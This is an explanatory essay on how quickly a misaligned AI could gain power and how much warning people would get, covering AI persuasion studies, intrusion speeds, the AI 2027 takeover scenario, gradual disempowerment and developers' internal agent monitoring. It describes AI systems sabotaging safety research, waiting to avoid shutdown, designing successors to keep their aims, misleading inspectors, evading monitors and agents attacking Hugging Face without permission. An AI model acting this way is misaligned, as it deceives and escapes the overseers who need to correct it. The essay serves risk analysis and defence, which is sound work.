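AI agents now do a good deal of AI companies' research work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without any human help. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
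| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing tasks for the agents, rather than from better models. The agents also performed unevenly, succeeding in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing in 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

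This unevenness matters because research needs many kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so the ones AI does badly hold back the rest. For example, an agent with an independent 46% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks would finish the whole project without help only 2% of the time. In practice, the agent can try again, or a person can correct it. Retrying is easy if a program can detect the failure, but it doesn't help much when the agent has misjudged what is worth studying. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that an AI agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

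OpenAI also found that each researcher's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure how much the agents ran, not what they achieved. The best outside evidence on results is about another company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would fit a year's progress into a little over six months. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

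METR had no comparison group, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress may also have sped up less on tasks that are harder to define. Even so, a near-doubling is a large effect, and it appeared while people were still directing the research. It is far smaller than the elevenfold rise in agents' working time at OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different companies, but we would expect such a gap if human judgement or computing power limits the work.

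### How much delay is left?

An AI could break into networks and copy itself very quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to take over a hardened network that no one was actively defending, and with enough computing power it could attack a hundred such networks in the same time. Against active defenders, the attack could take days or weeks, or fail. Transferring a copy of a large model might add a few hours. Finding enough chips to run the copies may take the longest, and there is no good public evidence on how long an AI could use stolen chips before their owners noticed. If the owners didn't check, an AI could go from its first break-in to a running copy within a few days.

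Runaway AI research would take longer. If more research labour can largely make up for limited computing power, the main delay would be training each new leading model, which takes roughly three months. Training four in succession would take about a year, unless the AI found a faster way to train them or got far enough by adjusting existing models. If extra labour is of little use without more computing power, progress would slow until more chips arrived.

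## How quickly can an AI gain power through people and institutions?

An AI that is short of chips could also try asking for them. Somebody has the authority to give it more computing power, connect it to a factory or approve its release, and persuading that person may be easier than breaking into a well-guarded network. How long this takes depends on what the AI needs from people:

- *Persuading one person* can take minutes.
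- *Changing public opinion, or an organisation's policy,* takes weeks to years, because many people have to hear the argument and then act on it together.
- *Gaining formal authority, or making people dependent on it,* usually takes years, because legislators have to change laws and organisations have to rearrange their work around the AI.

### How well does AI persuade people?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one side of a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model shifted opinions by almost 12 points relative to a control group. A month after participants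 talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they offered many facts. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by exploiting each person's psychology.

Opinions about famous politicians seem harder to change. Scientific American reports on an experiment in which AI argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,000 US adults and shifted their views by only a couple of points out of 100. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found larger effects.

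These results don't show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

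| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

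AI can also get people to do things. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults and found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI got these extra signatures mostly from people who already agreed with the petition, even though it changed opinions mostly among those who disagreed. An AI that needed help might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort and carries almost no risk, so the experiments are weak evidence of whether AI could talk people into something risky or illegal.

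Most of the effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This fading would matter a lot to an AI that needed lasting support, but hardly at all to one that needed a password or a signature today.

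All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. People outside a study might pay less attention or be less on their guard. In two studies with 3,208 Americans, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning people beforehand cut the AI's persuasive effect by about 46%. A model also persuades people less if they think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. But labelling a message as AI-written has not been shown to make it less persuasive.

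### How long does it take to move public opinion?

Suppose an AI wanted to shift average opinion by one point for ten months in a country of 50 million adults. If each conversation still had an effect of 1.9 points after ten months, the AI would have to talk to about 26 million people. With enough chips, it could hold all the conversations in an afternoon, but it would be hard to find that many people willing to spend 15 minutes talking to it.

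Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make a similar point about campaigns in general, that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also expect websites and messaging services to check more strictly who is using them as AI improves.

A misaligned AI released as a chatbot might already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A slight slant in a popular chatbot's answers could reach more people than most political campaigns do, and nobody would notice it from a single conversation. Researchers could look for a slant by asking the model the same questions many times. An AI could also wait to slant its answers until just before a close election, when even a small, brief shift in opinion might change the result.

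Real influence campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that had used ChatGPT.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was the staff's own research, according to Antoniuk (2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked and to write scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it (CyberScoop, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

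The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets over roughly 15 months. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people liked or replied to.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most score 1 or 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, its first high ratings. But an official denial shows only that a rumour spread widely enough to worry officials, not that it changed many people's minds. OpenAI also thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

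People ran these campaigns with AI as a tool, and the public hears only about the ones that were detected, so they can't show what a more capable AI would achieve by itself. But they do suggest that gaining trust is the slow step. ChatGPT could write an article in a minute, while the operators needed months to build a front that editors and employees would trust.

### Why does persuading one person rarely give an AI control?

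Most people can't hand over much power to an AI even if they want to. A company's finance director may need a second signature for a large payment, and a minister who wants a new law needs a majority in parliament. Some jobs carry exceptional authority. A US president, for example, can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, but other people still have to carry out the order.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any particular official. If a decision needs five officials to agree, and each decides independently, the AI's chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If any one of the five can make the decision alone, the chance is 83%.

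The usual reply is that an attacker can try many targets and needs to succeed with only the weakest. If 100 organisations each required five signatures, the AI would have about a 22% chance of succeeding in at least one. Many divisions of authority are also weaker in practice than on paper, since the second signatory may approve whatever the first has signed. If all five officials ask the same AI for advice, their decisions aren't independent, and one misleading answer might persuade all five.

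However, repeated attempts create witnesses. If the AI approached 100 people and 70 refused, and each who refused had a 5% chance of reporting the conversation, there would be a 97% chance of at least one report. Whether that stopped the AI would depend on who read the report and whether they took it seriously, since large organisations receive reports of attempted fraud all the time.

The AI would have the best chance where a few people make an important decision and already rely on it for information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention one such case, in which a misaligned AI influences its auditors. It wouldn't have to find them or invent a reason to talk to them, and their approval could give it access to far more computers and customers. But auditors have more time and more reason for suspicion than survey participants, and they can examine records of the AI's actions as well as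 what it tells them. The persuasion experiments didn't test anyone in that position.

### Do institutions or competitors set the pace?

It takes longer still for AI to gain formal authority, or for organisations to become dependent on it, because organisations have to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how quickly society transforms will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

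Kapoor and colleagues mention that clinical trials are slow, but they don't treat such delays as fixed. They want researchers to ask whether drug testing could safely become faster, perhaps by doing more of it on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a stronger claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that the use of AI in high-stakes fields has lagged decades behind its invention.

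On the opposing view, competition removes much of this delay. A bank may want an employee to check every loan, but if its rivals use AI to approve loans in seconds, it could lose customers until it does the same. An army may face the same pressure when its enemy's drones react faster than any human operator. Institutions could therefore automate fully even if none of them thinks it wise, because each expects to lose by holding back.

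Business surveys provide some evidence on both views. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025, it broadened the question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, so the first row of the table isn't comparable with the others. The figures come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied), and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

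| US businesses using AI | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| To produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) |
| In any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| In any business function, firms with 250 or more staff | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (early October 2026) |

At the recent pace, half of US businesses would be using AI in about three years. That is faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but using AI is far from handing control to it. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change.

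*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found a similar contrast between wide use and small effects. Although 69% of firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

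There is less evidence about governments. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before. But such a count includes tools that summarise documents as well as any that help decide who gets a benefit, so it doesn't show how much authority officials have given up.

For the typical firm, these figures support Kapoor and colleagues. But the AI companies themselves have moved much faster. At OpenAI, for example, agents' working time has risen elevenfold. Competition has had its strongest effect there because the work is digital, the staff understand the technology, and rivals are close behind.

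A few organisations that control chips, money or weapons would be far more useful to an AI seeking power than the typical firm, which it wouldn't need. The average across firms is weak evidence of how quickly those few will delegate. Neither business survey measures the most relevant figure, which is how many decisions firms let AI make without a person's approval.

### When does slowness not protect people?

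Slow institutions give people time to object, but only if they see something to object to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe without any obvious moment of attack in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

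1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at these jobs, each institution has a reason to replace them. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to listen to them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies can afford to ignore a strike, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that officers will refuse an order.
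4. Losses in one part of society make the others worse. Companies run by AI can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-written news and entertainment can change what voters want.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Suppose a ministry uses AI to sort applications for disability benefits. The AI does this well, so the ministry lets it decide the simple cases, and later all of them. The ministry then stops training people to assess claims. Ten years later, ministers still have the legal power to take the decisions back, but nobody on their staff knows how to make them. Every step was legal and saved money, and applicants may have welcomed the faster decisions.

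People could lose influence to AI over decades, yet the time might not help them prevent it. People usually respond to a threat after an alarming event, such as an accident or a break-in, and a gradual loss of influence may not cause one. Each step brings immediate benefits, while the loss is small and hard to measure. By the time people noticed the loss, they might depend too heavily on AI to reverse it.

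A misaligned system could take advantage of the same process by being useful and waiting for people to give it more authority. But AI companies release new leading models every few months, so the system might be replaced long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. Its plan would work only if its successors shared its aims or it found a way to stay in use.

Several gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' version, assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. One objection is that an interruption could give people a chance to change course. For instance, a scandal over wrongly refused benefits might lead the ministry to hire human assessors again.

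Another objection is that people can delegate work without losing control of it. Shareholders, for example, let managers run companies but can still dismiss them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the option to replace it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could replace officials completely.

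A third objection is that AI systems could help prevent the problem if they did what their users wanted. People could ask them which laws to oppose, or how to keep their own influence. But good advice wouldn't restore the bargaining power of workers nobody needed to employ. It also wouldn't stop competition between companies or countries, because each might see the danger and still be afraid to slow down alone.

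It is also unclear whether all humans would lose power. The people who owned the AI companies or commanded the automated police might keep theirs, at least for a while. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it would be a dictatorship or oligarchy rather than the disempowerment of all of humanity.

Very few firms in the business surveys report that AI has changed how many people they employ, which suggests that the second step has barely begun. The surveys can't show whether the later steps would follow. The incentives to replace people are plausible, because companies already respond to them. The last step is much less certain, because societies have often taken back powers they had given away, though never from institutions that could run without people.

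## Would slow physical steps give people time to stop a misaligned system?

A society can hand over authority so gradually that nobody raises the alarm. New factories, laboratories and fleets of robots are much easier to notice, so an AI that needed them might give itself away years before it became dangerous. This argument for safety from delay has four premises:

1. A misaligned system would have to go through slow physical steps before it could take over.
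2. People could see those steps.
3. People would recognise them as dangerous.
4. People could respond in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴).

### Could a system take over without building anything?

A system that wanted to kill everyone and outlive them would probably have to wait until AI could sustain itself without people. One that didn't care about its own survival could use existing weapons, and one that only wanted control could leave the physical work to people.

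Humans have seized countries without building anything first. Joseph Stalin became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922 and used the post to appoint loyal officials. By the end of 1929 he had defeated his main rivals. He didn't have to create an army or an industry, because the existing ones already obeyed the party. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note that recommended removing Stalin from the post. Senior party members heard this warning in May 1924 but kept him anyway, partly because some of them were more afraid of Leon Trotsky.

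The order of events matters more than the total delay. If an AI gained control first and built its robots afterwards, building them might take ten years without giving people any more time to prevent the takeover.

### Would people know what they were looking at?

Large building projects are hard to hide, but hiding their purpose is easier. A factory that makes warehouse robots looks the same whether or not the AI that designed the robots plans to misuse them later, and a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus may be developing a vaccine or a weapon.

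From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union took advantage of this ambiguity by running much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and appeared to develop civilian medicines. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Defenders of the argument from delay reply that experiments for a particular weapon are specific enough to recognise. Vaccine researchers and weapon-makers may buy the same equipment, but the weapon-makers eventually have to test for properties that only a weapon needs. Work on self-replicating machines should stand out too, since hardly anybody else is trying to make them.

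The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives some support to this reply. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. By the end of that year, police scientists had found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the cult's buildings, and a newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. Investigators could therefore detect sarin production from the traces it left. But the police didn't raid the buildings until 22 March, two days after cult members released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

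Recognisable weapons tests are also a small part of the physical work a takeover might need. Robots, chips and power stations take the longest to build and arouse the least suspicion. If an AI spent eight years helping people build these and only the last two months on weapons tests, people would get two months of warning. An AI that ran the laboratory could shorten this warning by writing misleading reports about the tests' purpose.

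### What if the system is willing to wait?

A misaligned system that seemed helpful might not have to build anything in secret. Companies would build robots and automated laboratories to make money, and governments would build them to keep up with rivals. The system could cooperate until construction was finished. In that case, the slow steps would postpone the catastrophe without making it easier to prevent.

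The best-known story of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. It has two endings, and the table summarises the takeover ending. OpenBrain is a fictional American AI company, and Agent-4 and Agent-5 are its systems.

| Date in the story | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages safety research but doesn't try to escape | Researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is two months behind |
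| December 2027 | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to serve its own aims, avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off | Senior officials come to depend on its advice |
| 2028 | Agent-5 designs factories and directs the workers who build them | The US and China waive regulations in special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | Agent-5 and China's AI design a joint successor, which waits | People trust the AI more with every week that passes without an attack |
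| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | They have no means of resisting |

In the scenario, the attack comes two and a half years after officials grow dependent on the AI, and everyone can see the factories being built. But people's last plausible chance to keep control comes in December 2027, before most of the robots exist. They do get a recognisable warning then, but it comes from research on the AI itself rather than from anything the AI builds, and they decide that slowing down would be more dangerous than carrying on.

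In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains why the AI stays with the company instead of escaping. If it escaped, it might get caught, and it would have far fewer chips than the systems it left behind. It would also lose the chance to advise the most powerful people in the world. Lifland says the AI loses little by waiting once it is confident of its control, and gains time to make sure its machines can run without humans. He is not confident about exactly how long it would wait. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, because it would give up so little by keeping people alive.

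AI Futures Project says in its summary of the scenario that the AI has little difficulty getting people to use it everywhere, because they already wanted to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours that robots would be useful for making money, mending roads and winning wars, whatever the AI's aims. Asked how much regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would delay the build-up, he answered "Enormously" and said this was why it took a whole year in the story.

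Kokotajlo's team guessed that superintelligent managers could convert an economy about five times as fast as the US did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo reasons that the best industrialists work much faster than ordinary managers, so human ability probably isn't close to any natural limit. That may be right, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. Denain and Rivière, who assumed human managers, thought it was clearly possible to make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. The team's scenario reaches 12 million robots of all kinds a year by the end of 2028.

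A slower build-up would make waiting riskier for the AI, because it would have to avoid discovery for longer. If it ran a 3% risk of exposure each month, it would have about a 60% chance of exposure over the 30 months from December 2027 to mid-2030. At 0.5% a month, the chance would be only 14%. How much a delay protects people therefore depends on how likely they are to discover the misalignment each month.

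The AI also has to avoid replacement by a newer model with different aims. In the story, it does this by designing its own successor. Lifland thinks the case for an early escape is strongest for an AI that can't do this, since it will lose its influence anyway. Such an AI would probably also be weaker, so its attempt would be more likely to fail visibly.

### What have the scenario's authors revised?

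The AI 2027 authors have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they thought 2027 was the most likely year but were never confident about it. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date to the end of 2030 and Lifland had moved his to the start of 2035.

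In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%. By April the forecasts were getting shorter again, and Kokotajlo brought forward his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

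The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

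These revisions are about how soon AI becomes very capable. They provide no evidence on whether such an AI would be patient, or whether governments would waive their rules for its factories.

### Does dependence on people make rebellion too risky?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a misaligned system would have to wait long. In *Foom & Doom 1* he discusses the objection that killing everyone would be murder-suicide for an AI that still needed human workers. He accepts that the AI could first gain power and let the world build chips and robots for a few decades, but he expects it could kill everyone after very little preparation and rebuild from what they left behind.

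In one thought experiment, all humans die at once, leaving a single brilliant AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI would have plenty of time to learn how to make new chips.

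Critics reply that the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks, cutting power to nearly all the world's chips. That is a serious problem for an AI that fills a data centre, but not for one that runs on a chip with its own solar panel. Byrnes expects the second kind, because he thinks human-level AI will eventually need only about one gaming graphics card. However, he expects this from a type of AI that nobody has invented yet. Today's largest models need far more, so the critics have the stronger case for systems like these.

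If an AI depends on human supply chains, rebellion becomes more dangerous for it. Any supplier or worker might report it or refuse to help, and governments could freeze its money and arrest its helpers.

Dependence also makes failed attempts more useful to people. Suppose that monitoring stops 90% of an AI's attempts to seize control of the computers it runs on. If failures had no consequences, the AI could try 20 times and have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If people shut it down after the first failure, its chance would be 10%. An AI that needs its developer's data centre has much more to lose from a failed attempt than one that could survive anywhere, which might keep operating after a failure.

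An AI in this position might prefer to bargain. It could admit that its aims differ from its developer's in return for, say, a promise that it won't be deleted. Both sides could gain from this if the AI thought rebellion would probably fail. But the AI couldn't go to court to enforce the promise, and the developer couldn't easily check whether the confession was complete.

Bargaining could also help an AI divide people. Lifland describes two ways an escaped AI might bargain. It could offer its services to a country that has enough chips to host it, or it could release a disease and give the vaccine only to countries that agree to work for it. Depending on people gives an AI a reason to cooperate with some of them, but does not necessarily give it a reason to leave the rest alone.

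### How quickly do people respond to a warning?

Past emergencies show a wide range of response times.

| Danger | First public sign | Official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, Taiwan | 31 December 2019 | Checked passengers arriving from Wuhan | Same day |
| Log4Shell software flaw, US | 9 December 2021 | Ordered federal agencies to deal with it | 8 days |
| Covid-19, UK | 31 December 2019 | Announced a national lockdown | 83 days |
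| Boeing 737 MAX, US | 29 October 2018 (first crash) | Grounded the aircraft | 135 days |

The responses in the table differ too much in size to be used to rank governments. Checking passengers costs almost nothing compared with closing most of an economy. But officials evidently move faster when the danger is clear and the remedy is cheap. After the first 737 MAX crash, people could still blame the pilots or the airline's maintenance. The US grounded the aircraft three days after a second crash, when the two accidents had killed 346 people. Shutting down robot factories that produced much of a country's income would be one of the most expensive responses, and the evidence for doing it might be no clearer than the evidence against the 737 MAX was after its first crash.

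A quick order doesn't remove the danger immediately either. Log4Shell was a flaw in free software used in a huge number of products, and it let attackers take control of computers. Attackers were already using it by 1 December, eight days before it became public. The US government gave its agencies until 23 December to act, but an official review later warned that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or more.

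Delay does more harm when the danger grows faster. In mid-March 2020 the UK's epidemic was doubling roughly every three days, so a week's delay multiplied infections about fivefold. The UK's official inquiry estimated in 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. A robot population that doubled once a year would grow by 17% in the 83 days the UK took to lock down. In the same time, an AI that broke into a network every 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median in AISI's undefended test, could break into 129 networks one after another.

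Slow physical steps can give even a slow government time to stop a misaligned system, provided that people recognise the danger while they still have the power to act. Drafting, passing and enforcing a new law takes much longer than issuing an emergency order. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, and a robot population that doubled every year would grow more than eightfold in that time.

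Defenders might respond faster if they had capable AI of their own. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises the scenario for giving AI's powers to only one side, and argues that the biological attack in it would be far from certain to succeed if defenders had those powers too. The objection is strongest if the defenders' AI is independent of the attacker. In the scenario, OpenBrain relies on the misaligned system for computer security. China's AI is independent and works out what is happening, but it is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with its American rival instead of warning anyone.

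## What should be monitored first?

People can stop a misaligned system only if they notice something while there is still time to act. Monitoring therefore helps only if:

time from first visible sign to irreversible harm > gap between checks + time to respond

Suppose inspectors check every 30 days and a government takes 60 days to act on what they find. A sign that appears just after a check goes unseen until the next one, so the government may not act until 90 days after it appears. If a factory takes a year to build and looks suspicious from the first day, the government can still stop it about nine months before it is finished. But if a computer intrusion does its damage in three days, the inspectors will probably arrive too late. Even with constant checks, the government would need 60 days to respond.

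Between these extremes, the outcome depends on when an inspection happens to fall. If the harm becomes irreversible 75 days after the first sign, an inspector has to see the sign within 15 days to leave the government the 60 days it needs. With monthly inspections, there is an even chance that one falls within those 15 days.

A slow scenario also gives inspectors several chances to notice the danger. In the factory example, ten monthly checks would come early enough. If each had an independent 30% chance of revealing the danger, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. But inspectors who believe on their first visit that the factory makes warehouse robots will probably still believe it on their tenth, so the real chance could be much closer to 30%.

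### What could people see, and how early?

The table applies the rule to the main scenarios. The warning times are rough judgements based on the delays in each scenario, and they hold only if people recognise the sign when they see it.

| Scenario | What people could observe | Who could observe it | Warning before irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion and self-copying | Agents' actions, unusual logins, large data transfers | The developer, the target, cloud companies | Hours to weeks |
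| Runaway AI research | Training runs, computing use, test results | The developer | Months |
| Seizing existing weapons or infrastructure | Unexpected commands, requests for new permissions | Operators, armed forces | Minutes to weeks |
| Known pathogen | DNA orders, laboratory access | Suppliers, laboratory managers | Weeks |
| New pathogen | The same, over many more rounds of work | Suppliers, laboratory managers | Months or more |
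| Robot-based takeover | Chip shipments, power connections, factory building | Suppliers, regulators, neighbours | Years |
| Gradual loss of authority | Decisions that AI makes without a person's approval | Auditors, legislators, staff | Years to decades |

The developer may be able to see more than its two rows show. If an AI plans on its developer's computers, the developer might find traces of the plan before any supplier receives an order.

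Cotra also suggests watching for signs that an AI model is making itself less dependent on people, since a model that tried to take over in the near future would have to do this. But she warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put protections in place, because a takeover could come earlier.

### Do developers watch their own agents closely enough?

More is publicly known about OpenAI's monitoring than about most other companies'. An AI model reviews what the company's internal agents do and passes suspicious cases to people. In July 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test this system for three weeks. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

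Researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could review 75% to 94% of the agent activity of the company's strongest models, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). The figure was 99.2% for the company's internal programming agents, although a fault had left about a tenth of that activity unmonitored from May to July. At first, the system didn't cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

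High monitoring coverage is less reassuring if the unmonitored activity is all of one kind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that its production guardrails would have classified the behaviour as unsafe.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring in which probes read a model's internal activity, a second model reviews the first model's behaviour, further AI agents investigate, and people respond.

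The July attack also shows why a fast alarm isn't enough. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) gives the sequence. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board, and some going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the same message board, but the people on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later. The checks were almost continuous, but nobody used the warning time they provided. Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

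Once OpenAI took the danger seriously, it could act without waiting for a court or a new law. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August, by which time the run had met new safety requirements.

An overnight delay in reviewing alerts may be too long for the fastest scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a hardened but undefended network in about 15 hours. If a monitor flagged such an attack after one hour and nobody looked at the alert until the next morning, 16 hours later, the attack would already be over. The developer needs either staff on duty at all hours or a monitor that can suspend an agent before a person reviews the alert. Automatic suspension would sometimes interrupt harmless work, but this is easy to reverse.

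Monitors may also get worse at telling what an agent intends. The newsletter Transformer reports that much of OpenAI's system relies on models writing out their reasoning when they do something difficult. GPT-6 Astra relies on written reasoning less than its predecessor did, and it can tell when somebody is testing it. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute.

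Anthropic also monitors its internal agents, and METR (2026) describes a three-week outside test of part of that system. The tester found several new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's own assessment of sabotage risk. Both tests depended on an invitation from the company, so their encouraging results apply only to those two companies.

### Do reporting laws give outsiders enough time?

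Governments mostly learn about trouble inside an AI company when the company tells them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

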